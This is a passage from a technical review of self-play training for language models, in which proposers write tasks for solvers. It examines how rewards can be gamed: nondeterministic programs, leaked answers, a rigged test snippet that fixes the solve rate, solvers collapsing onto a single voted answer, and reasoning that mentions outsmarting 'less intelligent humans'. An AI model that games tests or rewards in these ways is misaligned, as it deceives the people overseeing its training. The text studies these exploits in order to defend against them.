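The solution, called PAIRED, adds a rival solver. The adversary, which builds the mazes, is rewarded with the rival's score minus the solver's score. Both score zero in an impossible maze, so the adversary earns nothing. To earn a positive reward, it has to build a maze that the rival can solve and the solver can't. If quick solutions score higher than slow ones, the adversary earns most from the easiest such maze, because the rival finishes it soonest.

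This reward estimates what Dennis and colleagues call regret, which is the best score any agent could achieve in a given maze minus the solver's score. The estimate uses the rival's score in place of the best possible one.

They tested the trained solvers on mazes designed by people, with ten trials for each of five training runs.

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
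| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Adversary paid for failure | 10% | 0% |
| Randomly placed blocks | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED was also the only method in which the mazes the solver could complete kept getting longer during training. But it failed in most trials on both test mazes, and its 18 per cent success rate represents only nine successes in 50 trials.

The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the rival's skill. Both agents try each maze several times, and the adversary earns the rival's best score minus the solver's average score. Suppose that a maze is solvable, that success scores 1 and failure 0, and that each agent gets eight attempts. If the solver succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts, the exact regret is 0.9. But a rival that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has only a 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 0.08, chance of solving the maze at least once. The adversary's average reward is then 0.08 − 0.10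 = −0.02, so training discourages it from proposing a maze that could have taught the solver a great deal. The adversary earns about the same for a maze that is too hard for the rival as for an impossible one.

The theory also depends on how strong the rival is. Dennis and colleagues define regret using a rival trained to perform as well as it can in the maze, but their algorithm trains the rival alongside the solver. They prove that if the adversary and the rival together find the best response to the solver, and the solver can't do better against them, then the solver's worst-case regret is as small as possible. Without that coordination, they prove only that the solver does at least as well as the rival in every maze, which guarantees very little if the rival is weak.

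A rival of equal ability brings back a familiar problem. If both agents have a success chance of *q* and the rival makes *k* attempts, the average reward is

[1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ] − *q* = (1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

This is exactly the average reward under Zhao and colleagues' rule, 1 − *s* with a cut-off. With eight attempts, a maze with four identical corridors and time to try only one in each attempt therefore gives an average reward of 0.65, the same as a four-option question that the solver has to guess.

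A perfect rival would not solve this, because exact regret compares the solver with the best agent for that particular maze, and some agent always happens to turn into the right corridor. The exact regret of the blind choice is therefore 0.75, even though the solver cannot learn which corridor to take. The regret reward rules out impossible tasks, but it can still be positive for tasks that depend on hidden information.

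PAIRED also needed changes to train reliably. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) tested several on racing tracks, mazes and a two-legged walker. One gave the adversary and both solvers a bonus for varying their choices. The paper reports that the improved PAIRED performed comparably to methods that store useful environments and replay them. Some of PAIRED's weakness may therefore have come from unstable training rather than from the regret reward itself.

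In Lu and colleagues' check on search questions, a solver that has the proposer's documents acts a little like a rival. Its advantage does not depend on training a second model.

### Separate terms for validity, difficulty and variety

*Automated Curricula Through Setter-Solver Interactions* (Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) trains its proposer to produce goals that the solver reaches at a requested success rate, instead of rewarding it for the solver's failures. The requested rates are spread evenly from near 0 to near 1, so the solver gets both easy and hard goals. Another network, the judge, learns from the solver's past results to predict how likely the solver is to reach a new goal.

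Three penalties train the proposer. One of them, the feasibility penalty, is the squared difference between the chance of success the judge predicts and the chance requested, both measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If the requested chance is 0.5, the penalty is about 4.8 for a goal with a predicted chance of 0.1, and about 21 for a goal with a predicted chance of 0.01. An apparently impossible goal therefore gets a very large penalty, whereas 1 − *s* would give it the highest reward.

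But some requests are for success rates close to zero, and an impossible goal fits those well. The judge can't distinguish a goal that nobody could reach from one that is too hard for the current solver. The validity penalty counteracts this by making the proposer more likely to produce goals that the solver has reached, even by accident while pursuing something else. The coverage penalty discourages the proposer from repeating the same few goals.

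Racanière and colleagues tested the penalties in a simulated room where the solver had to bring a given colour, or two given colours side by side, to the centre of its view. In the two-colour task, the hardest, the solver sometimes had to move objects into place, and removing any one of the three penalties made it substantially worse. With one colour, several combinations of fewer penalties were enough. In a grid world where the solver combined coloured objects, it needed the validity and coverage penalties, while the feasibility penalty only made the results more consistent. Each condition had just three training runs.

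A proposer trained against a learned judge might find goals that the judge misjudges. Racanière and colleagues compared the judge's predictions with the solver's results on the proposed goals, and the averages soon matched closely. When they requested success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the solver did only slightly better than requested. They attribute this to a delay in training, because the solver improved a little before it attempted the goals. These results give no sign that the proposer was exploiting the judge on a large scale, although averages can hide individual errors.

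The proposer found a loophole in the validity penalty. In the grid world, it settled on trivial solutions unless Racanière and colleagues ignored every episode in which the solver failed to pick up an object. Plappert and colleagues later needed a similar rule for goals in which Alice had moved nothing.

None of the three penalties measures whether a goal is worth learning. Racanière and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car learning to do flips, which would be difficult and novel but not very useful. When they knew which goals they wanted the solver to reach, they added another penalty that steered the proposer towards them. When those goals were pairs of bright colours, practising only on them taught the solver nothing, because it almost never reached one. The solver eventually learned to reach them with the ordinary proposer, and much sooner with the targeted one. The targeted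 proposer had less of an advantage in the grid world, partly because the solver could already reach some of the wanted goals early in training.

Li and colleagues divide their reward for spatial-reasoning tasks in a similar way. In Racanière and colleagues' system, the simulator measures whether the solver has found the requested colour, so a success proves that the goal was valid. Many language-model systems lack such a check. When a model's answer matches a reference answer that nobody has checked independently, both may contain the same mistake.

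## How can a proposer exploit a code executor or a test suite?

Running a program produces a reference answer without relying on a model's guess. Zhao and colleagues use a code executor, software that runs each proposed program and records its output, partly because learned reward models are prone to gaming. But a program has a single right answer only if it finishes, returns the same value every time, and leaves nothing behind that changes a later run. The marking code must also be able to compare that value exactly with the solver's answer.

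### Programs without a single right answer

These four invented functions break the conditions in different ways:

```python
import datetime

def first(colours):
    return list(set(colours))[0]

def dated(x):
    return x + datetime.date.today().day

def logged(x):
    open("log.txt", "a").write("x")
    return x + len(open("log.txt").read()) // 10

def add(a, b):
    return a + b
```

The function `first` turns a list of colours into a set and returns whichever colour comes first. The order of a Python set depends on the hash of each item, a number that Python computes from the item's contents. For text, Python also adds random values to the hash, as Python's *PEP 456* describes. These hashes stay the same within one Python session but differ between sessions, according to Real Python, a tutorial site. So `first` can return red every time until someone restarts Python, and then return blue.

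Hashes can even change the output of a random number generator that has a fixed starting point, or seed, and should therefore produce the same numbers every time. Dude (2018) reported on Python's bug tracker that a seed containing text gave different numbers in each new process.

Two runs of `dated` agree if they happen on the same day. The function `logged` has a side effect. Each call adds a letter to a file that remains afterwards, so the function returns `x` on the first nine calls and `x + 1` on the next ten. The last function, `add`, is repeatable, but `add(0.1, 0.2)` returns 0.30000000000000004 because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. An exact comparison therefore rejects a solver that answers 0.3.

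A program may also never finish. No general method can predict whether a program will stop, so developers set a time limit. The limit makes some results unpredictable again, since a program that needs almost all of the allowed time may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one.

### Three checks on proposed programs

Zhao and colleagues first run the program on the proposed input and require it to return a value without an error. This blocks tasks such as dividing by zero, which have no output to predict. It also stops the proposer from supplying a wrong reference answer.

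The second check rejects programs that use any of 15 listed modules and functions. Zhao and colleagues introduce it as protection against damage to the Python environment, but it also blocks several ways of making an output unpredictable. Banning `random` stops a program from using it to pick a colour, and banning `time` and `datetime` stops it from reading the clock. The ban on `threading` excludes programs whose output depends on which of two simultaneous jobs finishes first. The list also includes `hashlib`. Its standard functions give the same result on every run, but they scramble data so thoroughly that a solver could hardly work out the result by reasoning.

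The third check calls the function twice and rejects the task if the results differ. Zhao and colleagues chose two runs to save compute. A program that picks one of four colours at random gives the same colour twice a quarter of the time, so some random programs get through. But a proposal that fails a check earns −1, while a blind guess between four options earns 0.650 on average. Proposing random colours therefore earns

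0.25 × 0.650 − 0.75 × 1 ≈ −0.59.

This makes openly random programs unprofitable, even though the check doesn't catch all of them.

The function `first` avoids the penalty because Zhao and colleagues' published checking code makes both calls in the same Python session, where the order of the set doesn't change. PyPI's *nondet*, a tool that reruns functions in fresh processes, comes with a warning that calling a function twice in one session misses the most common source of unpredictability in Python. `first` also uses no forbidden module, so it passes all three checks and can earn the full reward for a blind guess.

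Developers can close this gap by fixing the random value in Python's hashes, or by repeating the check in a new session. But a repeatable output can still be practically impossible to predict:

```python
def f(x):
    for _ in range(1000):
        x = (1103515245 * x + 12345) % 2**31
    return (x // 65536) % 4
```

This function always returns the same number for the same `x`. A solver that can't run code would have to multiply ten-digit numbers about a thousand times or find a shortcut. If the solver guesses instead, the proposer earns about as much as with `first`. Because the task is valid, a validity check can't exclude it.

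The checks are still essential. Pu and colleagues saw irreversible collapse under every reward they tried when there was no validity filter.

In Zhao and colleagues' two other puzzle types, the solver has to find an input that produces a known output, or write a program. In the first type, any input that produces the output counts as correct, even if it differs from the proposer's. The second type is more open to abuse. The proposer takes an existing program, chooses ten inputs and adds a message to help the solver. The solver sees the message and the first five inputs with their outputs, and must write a program that gives the right outputs for all ten.

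Zhao and colleagues keep five input-output pairs hidden so that the solver can't succeed by listing the visible answers in its program. But the proposer chooses the order of the inputs, and nothing constrains its message. Suppose the program returns the absolute value of a number, the visible inputs are 1 to 5, the hidden inputs are −1 to −5, and the message is unhelpful. A solver that returns the number unchanged fits everything it can see but fails on every hidden input. It is penalized for a reasonable answer even though the executor computes every output correctly.

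### What the proposer wrote in practice

One design that Zhao and colleagues abandoned failed in a way that resembles gaming. To make tasks harder over time, they required about half of the new programs to build on one to three earlier ones, and they rejected any program that didn't use all of its assigned parts. The proposer often took an earlier program *g* and returned *g*(*x*) unchanged, which satisfied the requirement. The difficulty reward doesn't explain this behaviour, since the new task was no harder than the old one. Zhao and colleagues suggest running both programs and penalising identical results, but they did not pursue the idea.

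Zhao and colleagues also compared the proposer's programs with the solver's programs for the same job. On average, the proposer's scored 0.27 points higher on a measure of how hard code is to follow, and the researchers conclude that the proposer often makes its code look more convoluted. The gap is small, because a single extra `if` adds at least one point on this kind of scale. Proposed programs also became more complex during training, although the reward did not include complexity. Either padding or better problems could have caused the rise.

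Rewarding code complexity directly would also reward padding. Zhao and colleagues tried this with standard complexity measures, and also tried rewarding programs that differed from earlier examples, but neither reward helped much. They saw signs of collapse when they showed the proposer mainly recent tasks as examples instead of choosing evenly from all past tasks.

Zhao and colleagues removed comments from the code to make the tasks harder, but performance fell significantly. They suspect that comments give the solver hints and that some tasks are impossible without them. The reward formula gives the proposer an incentive to provide such hints. A hint that raises the solver's success rate from one in a hundred to one in four increases the proposer's average reward from 0.07 to 0.65.

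Some programs leaked the answer through variables defined outside the main function. Removing those variables lowered performance on the self-play tasks, so Zhao and colleagues left them in and argued that the solver might still learn by reasoning its way to a visible answer. But removing the leaks would also lower performance if they had only made the tasks easier, so the drop doesn't prove that leaked answers make good practice.

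The "uh-oh moment" mentioned earlier came at training step 132, while the Llama model was planning a task. Its reasoning included a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" and references to outsmarting intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues describe this as unexpected and potentially unsafe reasoning that shows a need for oversight, not as a case of reward gaming.

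### Planting bugs and choosing the tests

A proposer has more influence over the marking in Wei and colleagues' system for software repair, Self-play SWE-RL. It starts from a working software project, with no information about how to run the project's tests. A single 32-billion-parameter model plays both roles. As the proposer, it explores the project and submits five files:

- a patch that breaks the code
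- a list of test files
- a script that runs the tests
- a parser, which turns the test output into a list of passes and failures
- a second patch that removes or weakens tests so that they no longer reveal the bug.

The solver receives the broken project with its weakened tests. The only description of the bug it gets is the reverse of the second patch, which shows the tests its repair must pass. It earns 1 if the repair passes all of them and −1 otherwise. Wei and colleagues also had the model describe bugs in words, but the descriptions copied the tests, made little sense or all followed the same pattern.

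For valid bugs, the proposer's reward is the rescaled version of Zhao and colleagues' rule discussed earlier. It is 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the fraction of repair attempts that succeed, except that it is −0.8 when none or all succeed. With eight attempts, one success gives a reward of 0.775, four give 0.1 and five give −0.125. Wei and colleagues say the average reward is highest when each attempt has about a 0.2 chance of success, but the exact value is again 0.26, which gives an average reward of 0.37.

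A bug has to pass seven consistency checks. Wei and colleagues explain the purpose of only some of them, but you can tell which shortcuts each check blocks from what it measures.

| Requirement | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|
| Every listed test file exists in the original project, and the list covers every file that the second patch changes. | Inventing a test file with arbitrary demands, or keeping a weakened test during marking |
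| The parser reports a pass or failure for each test. | Submitting a bug that nobody can mark |
| More than a minimum number of tests pass on the original code. | Relying on tests that fail even without the bug |
| The bug patch changes a minimum number of files. | Making one tiny edit |
| A minimum number of tests that passed before now fail. | Presenting a harmless edit as a bug |
| Some failing tests pass once the second patch has weakened them. | Weakening unrelated tests, which would give the solver a misleading description |
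| Restoring any one changed file makes at least one failing test pass. | Padding the bug with edits that have no effect |

The last check also excludes some good bugs. If a test passes only when faults in two files are both repaired, restoring either file alone doesn't change its result. The check then rejects the bug unless restoring each file alone changes the result of some other test, even though repairing faults that depend on each other could be valuable practice.

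Wei and colleagues also guard against cheating by the solver. They restore the original test files before marking a repair, so the solver can't pass by editing them. They delete the project's version history because the solver could otherwise look up the correct code there.

Every bug should have at least one known repair, because the original code passes the required tests. Plappert and colleagues' robot experiments had a similar guarantee, since the proposer had to reach each goal itself. The guarantee for bugs holds only if the tests give reliable results.

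### Tests that fix the solve rate

Wei and colleagues analyse how a capable enough proposer could earn the maximum reward while teaching the solver nothing. If the proposer can write the tests, it can include one that passes at random 26 per cent of the time. The solve rate then can't exceed 26 per cent on average, however good the solver's repairs are.

Requiring the test to give the same result on every run doesn't prevent this, because the proposer can make the result depend on the text of the solver's repair. In simplified form, such a test could look like this:

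```python
def test_repair():
    code = open("module.py").read()
    if code == ORIGINAL:
        return
    random.seed(code)
    assert random.random() < 0.26
```

Any particular repair now either always passes or always fails. But the solver's eight attempts usually differ, so each has its own 26 per cent chance. The test recognises the original code and always passes it, so checking that the original works doesn't expose the trick.

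Wei and colleagues' first consistency check rules out new test files. But the proposer still writes the script and the parser, and in principle it could hide a similar trick in either.

Even if developers supply all the testing code, the proposer could put a random failure into the project's own code and make the whole project unreadable. A solver that can't find the fault does best by changing nothing. Wei and colleagues think this would be hard to prevent as long as the proposer can write arbitrary programs. They add that even a superintelligent model might not devise such a strategy if it didn't know about its training setup.

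The paper presents these strategies as theory and does not report that its proposer used them. But a milder version could arise by accident, because many real projects have tests that occasionally fail even when the code hasn't changed. If a bug's required tests include 26 that each independently pass 95 per cent of the time, all 26 will pass together only about 26 per cent of the time (0.95²⁶). The instructions tell the proposer to leave out tests that fail on the original code, but a test that fails once in twenty runs will usually pass when the proposer tries it. None of the seven checks reruns the tests on unchanged code to look for inconsistent results.

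A proposer with less freedom can still make tasks harder by adjusting a single kind of difficulty, as in the earlier example of padding with simple sums. Wei and colleagues mention longer and longer multiplications and, in software, the same type of bug in increasingly obscure code. They note that this strategy also works in Zhao and colleagues' system, where the executor would confirm that every answer is correct.

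Wei and colleagues propose restricting both the tasks and the training. They argue that the proposer should draw on large and varied collections of real code and stay close to its initial instructions, and that developers should stop training it well before it finds its own best strategy. In a game such as Go, by contrast, more self-play brings a program closer to the best strategy, which is what its developers want.

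### The difficulty reward made little difference

After 150 training steps, the share of problems that Wei and colleagues' model solved rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems) and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro (731 problems). It stayed ahead of a model trained on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and existing tests.

They then varied parts of the method and averaged the results over all 1,231 problems. Training the model only to plant bugs made it worse at solving real problems. Training it only to repair bugs from earlier self-play runs was also less effective than training both roles together.

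When Wei and colleagues simply asked the proposer for bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, and this version performed worst. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better. The best version mixed such removals with bugs created by undoing past improvements to the project.

The last variation removed the incentive to control the solve rate, so the proposer earned 1 for any bug that passed the consistency checks and −1 for any other. The full reward had only a "slight and largely negligible advantage" over this simpler one. Wei and colleagues suspect that a solve rate from eight attempts is too noisy, and that the proposer can learn little from a single number about how to write a better bug.

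Under the simpler reward, a test that passes at random earns the proposer no more than a sound one. Developers could therefore have used that reward in this experiment to remove the reason to rig the difficulty, with almost no loss in performance. The similar results also suggest that the proposer had not learned to exploit the solve rate in a way that seriously harmed training, although 150 steps may be too few for it to learn this. Small effects would be hard to see because the noise on SWE-bench Verified is typically about 2 percentage points.

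Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they trained the solver but not the proposer. Their general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 before training, 45.4 after training with an untrained proposer, and 46.8 after training with a trained one. Training the solver alone therefore produced about four fifths of the gain.

### When the proposer also writes the checker

A proposer that writes only a program and an input has to work within Python's rules, which are the same for every task. If it exploits the order of a set's elements, developers can change the executor once to remove that exploit from all future tasks. A proposer that also writes the checker can invent new rules each time, so developers have to examine every checker as well as its problem.

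Running the checker on a correct solution and a faulty one wouldn't expose the test that reads the solver's code, because it handles both as expected. A stricter trial would add harmless comments to the original code and run the tests again. A valid test should still accept the code, but the code-reading test would accept all of five such variants only about 0.1 per cent of the time (0.26⁵). The proposer could get around this by having its test ignore comments, and developers would then need variants that differ in other ways.

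In *SWE-growth* (2026), a later system for training on planted bugs, each project comes with designated tests, and the proposer supplies only the patch that breaks the code. A fixed teacher model attempts the same repair as the solver, with a matched interaction budget. If the teacher succeeds where the solver fails, the bug is probably repairable. Both models would fail about equally often on a random failure hidden in unreadable code, but also on a legitimate bug that neither can repair yet.

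## What goes wrong when models decide which answers are right?

Many tasks have no program that can check an answer. For example, Python can't run a word problem, and an essay has no single correct version. Some self-play systems therefore use models to grade answers, either by counting how often the solver's own answers agree or by asking a model to judge them.

### How R-Zero labels its own questions

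Huang and colleagues start *R-Zero* with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and train them in turns, keeping the solver's parameters fixed while the proposer trains. They prompt the proposer to write a new competition problem that fewer than 30 per cent of advanced high-school students could solve, and to give its final answer. Neither the reward nor the label depends on that final answer, because the reference answer comes from the vote among the solver's ten answers.

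The proposer earns the most when half of the answers match the vote, and it loses reward for repetition. Huang and colleagues find repeated questions by comparing every pair in a batch with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. A question without the required opening and closing tags earns zero.

After five training steps, the proposer is frozen and writes 8,000 questions. A question enters the training pool if three to seven of the solver's ten answers match the vote, which becomes the question's label. The solver then trains on the pool for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise. The next round starts from the updated models. This loop checks the solver's answers only against its other answers, whereas Lai and colleagues could check an integral by differentiating it.

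The loop improves the solver at first. The 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose from 42.57 to 45.01 with an untrained proposer and to 49.93 with a trained one. In separate tests, removing the repetition penalty lowered the average from 49.07 to 45.76, and removing the agreement band lowered it to 47.35.

Huang and colleagues justify a reward that peaks at one half with a result about how much a solver can still change. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt earns the solver's reward. The distance between the current solver and the best possible one is then at least

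*p*(1 − *p*) / (2β²),

where β controls how strongly training preserves randomness in the answers. The distance is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This lower limit is highest at *p* = ½. But "best possible" here means earning the most reward, and *R-Zero* rewards answers that match the vote. If the vote is wrong, the formula measures how far the solver can still move towards a mistake.

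### Difficulty, ambiguity and error produce the same vote

If ten answers to a question split six to four, the question may be clear but hard, it may have two readings, or it may contain contradictory conditions, so that the answer depends on which condition the solver uses. The vote count is the same in each case. As calculated earlier, a question with two equally defensible answers can earn more than a clear one.

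Even when a question is clear, the vote count doesn't show whether the majority is right. The table compares two questions, one that a solver gets right 60 per cent of the time and one that it gets right 40 per cent of the time. The solver gives only two answers to each question, the correct one and a tempting wrong one, and ties are broken at random.

| | Solver right 60% of the time | Solver right 40% of the time |
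|---|---|---|
| Average reward for the proposer | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Chance of passing the agreement band | 82% | 82% |
| Chance that the vote picks the right answer | 73% | 27% |

The proposer gets the same reward for both questions, and both are equally likely to enter the solver's training pool. On the harder question, the vote is right less often than a single attempt, because voting favours whichever answer is most common. A proposer that makes questions harder will therefore tend to make the labels less accurate.

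The agreement band also discards some of the labels most likely to be correct. It excludes questions with a vote of eight to two or better because they seem too easy, but these votes are more likely to be right than closer ones. In the 60 per cent case, the chance of a correct label drops from 73 to 69 per cent among the questions that pass.

### Label accuracy fell in every round

Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treated GPT-4o's answers as correct, and counted how often the votes matched them. A separate check used Google's Gemini and covered four rounds. They also tried having a single model play both roles.

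| Round | Labels correct according to GPT-4o | Labels correct in the four-round check | Labels correct with one model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 33.8% |

The single-model version had less accurate labels in every round, and its benchmark score declined after the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

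These percentages measure agreement with another model, GPT-4o, which can give an answer even when a question has none. The first-round solver scored 59 per cent on questions from the first round and 47 per cent on questions from the third. Huang and colleagues conclude that the questions became harder, but ambiguous questions would also lower the score, since GPT-4o might choose one reading and the solver another.

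Huang and colleagues doubt that falling label accuracy is the main reason *R-Zero*'s models decline after several rounds. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round, when 70.6 per cent of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the third round, when only 48.8 per cent were. The researchers see no common level of accuracy at which the models begin to decline, and suggest that a model trained only on its own output may lose variety and amplify its biases.

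This comparison uses the labels that produced each model's best score, but the scores declined after training on labels from later rounds. The smallest model's score barely changed in the second round, when 53.4 per cent of labels were correct, and fell by 2.1 points in the third, when 50.8 per cent were correct. The larger model gained 0.6 points with 48.8 per cent correct and lost 2.6 with 42.2 per cent. The two models' limits are therefore much closer together than 70.6 and 48.8 per cent. Wrong labels may have contributed more to the decline than Huang and colleagues conclude, but label accuracy falls over the rounds, so these figures can't separate its effect from that of continued training.

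### A solver can earn its reward by agreeing on a wrong answer

A wrong label also makes later votes on similar questions wrong more often. If the solver makes a tempting mistake 60 per cent of the time and the majority vote accepts it as the right answer, training makes the mistake more common. Once nearly all of the solver's ten answers repeat the mistake, the proposer gets almost no reward for the question and the agreement band excludes it as too easy, so the loop has no way to correct the mistake.

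Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can make it much less accurate. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on 7,500 competition problems without using the correct answers. The model attempted each problem eight times, and an attempt earned a reward if its answer matched the most common of the eight. The average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent. The maximum reward was apparently 2, with one point for agreement and one for a readable answer.

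By the end, the solver answered 1 to almost every problem. Its remaining accuracy came from the roughly 2.4 per cent of problems whose correct answer is 1.

The reasoning sometimes stayed sound even as the answers got worse. In one problem, the solver had to add the two values at which a curve has a vertical asymptote. It correctly found −2/3 and −1, added them to get −5/3, and then gave 1 as its final answer.

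Ye and colleagues attribute the collapse to all problems sharing the same model parameters. If the answer 1 happens to win slightly more votes than other answers, the update makes it more likely on every problem, so it wins even more votes. When all eight attempts at a problem agree, that problem no longer changes the solver. If a different answer appears, it is in the minority, so training discourages it even when it is correct.

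The same voting reward can also fail with more capable models. The accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model trained with it rose from 76.31 to 79.77 per cent and then fell to 75.09.

Ye and colleagues propose keeping a reward for agreement but leaving the words of the final answer out of the update, so that the solver can raise its reward only by changing its reasoning. Their full method also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a graded reward, which they refine by having the model compare pairs of solutions. The small model averaged 35.19 over nine benchmarks with this method, 35.55 when trained on the correct answers, and 32.64 at its best point under plain voting. The method prevents the collapse, but it can't correct a wrong vote, so reasoning that leads to a popular mistake still earns a reward.

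Ye and colleagues used a fixed set of problems and no proposer, so their experiment shows a failure of the solver and is not evidence of gaming by a proposer. *R-Zero* has some protection against such a complete collapse. It fixes the labels before each round of solver training, and if the solver answered 1 to everything, no question would pass the agreement band. The band does not protect against a solver whose repeated answers agree on the wrong answer to one type of question at a time.

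### Adding a judge that reads the question

A model that reads a question might reject it for being badly written, which a vote can't do. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a single 3-billion-parameter model plays the proposer, the solver and a judge. The judge scores questions and answers from 1 to 10, without a reference answer. A question gets 1 to 3 if it is unsolvable or contradicts itself, 4 to 7 if it is reasonable but ambiguous, and 8 to 10 if it is clear and sound. An answer with any factual or logical error should get no more than 3.

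The proposer's reward is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: the question's quality score, its difficulty (1 minus the average score of the solver's answers) and a score for correct formatting. A question enters the training pool only if its quality score is at least 0.7.

Chen, Wang and colleagues include the quality score because a difficulty reward alone could encourage unsolvable or ambiguous questions. But when the scores are averaged, a high difficulty score can make up for a low quality score. The invented scores below assume that formatting is perfect and that the judge's scores are divided by ten.

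| Question | Quality | Average answer score | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, and the solver answers it well | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Clear and hard | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Ambiguous | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
| Unsolvable | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

The proposer gets as much reward for the ambiguous question as for the hard one, and more for the unsolvable question than for the easy one. The filter keeps both bad questions out of the solver's training data, but in the published algorithm the proposer is still rewarded for them, so it still has an incentive to produce them. Giving rejected questions zero reward would remove that incentive wherever the judge recognises the fault.

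The judge is rewarded for producing exactly one readable score, whatever the score is, so its own training does little to keep it accurate. Because all three roles share parameters, training the proposer and the solver also changes the judge.

Training raised the average score over 22 benchmarks from 55.33 to 59.87 with the filter, but only to 56.15 without it. Most of the difference came from benchmarks unlike the example questions the proposer started from, where removing the filter lowered the average from 43.96 to 33.14. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain that bad questions spread because the proposer uses earlier questions as examples when writing new ones.

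Several kinds of degenerate output also appeared. The proposer sometimes wrote its question outside the tags, left a placeholder between them, or filled the space with a description of what it had been asked to do. The judge sometimes gave several scores at once, and the system then fell back on a neutral reward. With poorly chosen prompts, the proposer could drift into producing only open-ended writing tasks, and the model got worse on most benchmarks. These look more like formatting failures and a narrowing of topics than deliberate exploits of the difficulty reward.

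Training stayed stable for more than 250 steps. Chen, Wang and colleagues take the steady growth of the question pool as a sign that quality remained high. But the judge decides what enters the pool, so the pool would also keep growing if the judge became too lenient.

### Judges that only score answers

*Language Self-Play* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extended self-play without outside training data to open-ended tasks, with a fixed judge scoring the responses. *J-Zero* argues that a fixed judge limits this kind of training, because the solver eventually becomes good enough that the judge can't tell good responses from better ones, so it trains the judge too.

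The judge in *J-Zero* starts as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, which gives each response a single score. The proposer earns 1 minus the average score of the solver's responses, with a deduction for repetition. The reward includes a format check but no separate score for whether a task makes sense, so the proposer can earn a high reward for a nonsensical task that passes the format check and leads to poor responses.

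The solver has some protection from flawed tasks because it trains only on the tasks whose responses differ most in score. If all responses to an impossible task score badly, the spread is small and the task is unlikely to be selected. An ambiguous task can still be selected, because if the judge gives higher scores to responses based on one reading, the resulting spread makes the task look useful for training.

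*J-Zero* trains the judge without relying on the judge's own judgments by assuming that some responses are better because of how they were produced. The solver's response should be better than the proposer's, since only the solver is trained to answer. A response assembled from solved subtasks should be better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an outside judge, agreed with these assumptions only part of the time. It preferred the solver's response to the proposer's in 87.9 per cent of decided comparisons at first, and in about 66 per cent later. It preferred the assembled response in 21.1 per cent of the first round's comparisons, so most of the training labels for those comparisons were probably wrong. Its preference for the assembled response passed 50 per cent in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80 per cent.

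The solver's lead over the proposer shrinks, which the paper attributes to harder tasks that both models struggle with. Badly posed tasks could also shrink the lead, because neither model can write a convincing answer to a question that makes no sense.

The system nevertheless kept improving for ten rounds, and the 4-billion-parameter model's average on tasks with checkable answers rose from 44.91 to 54.38. *J-Zero* reports degeneration in the alternatives instead. *R-Zero* peaked after two rounds. A version with a fixed judge stopped improving after about three and finished at 52.72, still above *R-Zero*'s best result of 49.64. About two thirds of the full system's advantage over *R-Zero* therefore did not require training the judge, and some of it may have come from knowledge already in the reward model.

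A judge can also fail much faster. Ye and colleagues replaced the vote with each of three models trained to score steps of reasoning, and all three led to collapse within 30 to 40 training steps. With one of them, accuracy rose from 53.1 to 55.2 per cent by step 20, then fell to zero around step 40. The set of problems was again fixed, so the solver had learned to get high scores from the judge without solving them.

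### Disagreement between several solvers

When all ten answers from one solver agree, the question may be easy, or the solver may be repeating the same mistake. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Selvendran and Zhang (2026) try to separate these cases by adding two solvers to a trained Qwen3-4B solver: the same solver with more random sampling, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from a different model family. Each solver answers the question ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes its vote.

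The disagreement score is the entropy of the three votes (a measure of how evenly they are spread), divided by log 3. It is 0 if all votes agree, 0.58 if they split two to one, and 1 if all three differ. The proposer's reward is half of this score, plus a term for how evenly all 30 answers divide, minus the repetition penalty.

Taking each solver's most common answer before comparing solvers removes some random variation. If every solver's answers vary but 12 is the most common for each, the disagreement score is 0. If both Qwen solvers always answer 12 and Llama always answers 15, the score is 0.58, even though no solver's answers vary. A reward based on either Qwen solver alone would be 0 in that case.

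After one round with the new reward, average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics was 45.69 per cent, compared with 44.35 for *R-Zero*. Accuracy on GSM8K, which has simpler word problems, fell from 89.99 to 89.39. The 1.34-point gain is small, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the proposer had one more round of training than the baseline's. Computing the reward also took about three times as many GPU-hours.

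The disagreement scores suggest that much of the random variation remains. Their average rose from 0.609 to 0.718 over eight batches. A two-to-one split scores 0.58, so all three votes must have differed on at least roughly a third of the questions by the end, unless missing responses distorted the average. On those questions, the two Qwen solvers disagreed even though their parameters are identical. For each of these questions, either at least two of the three votes were wrong or the question had no single answer.

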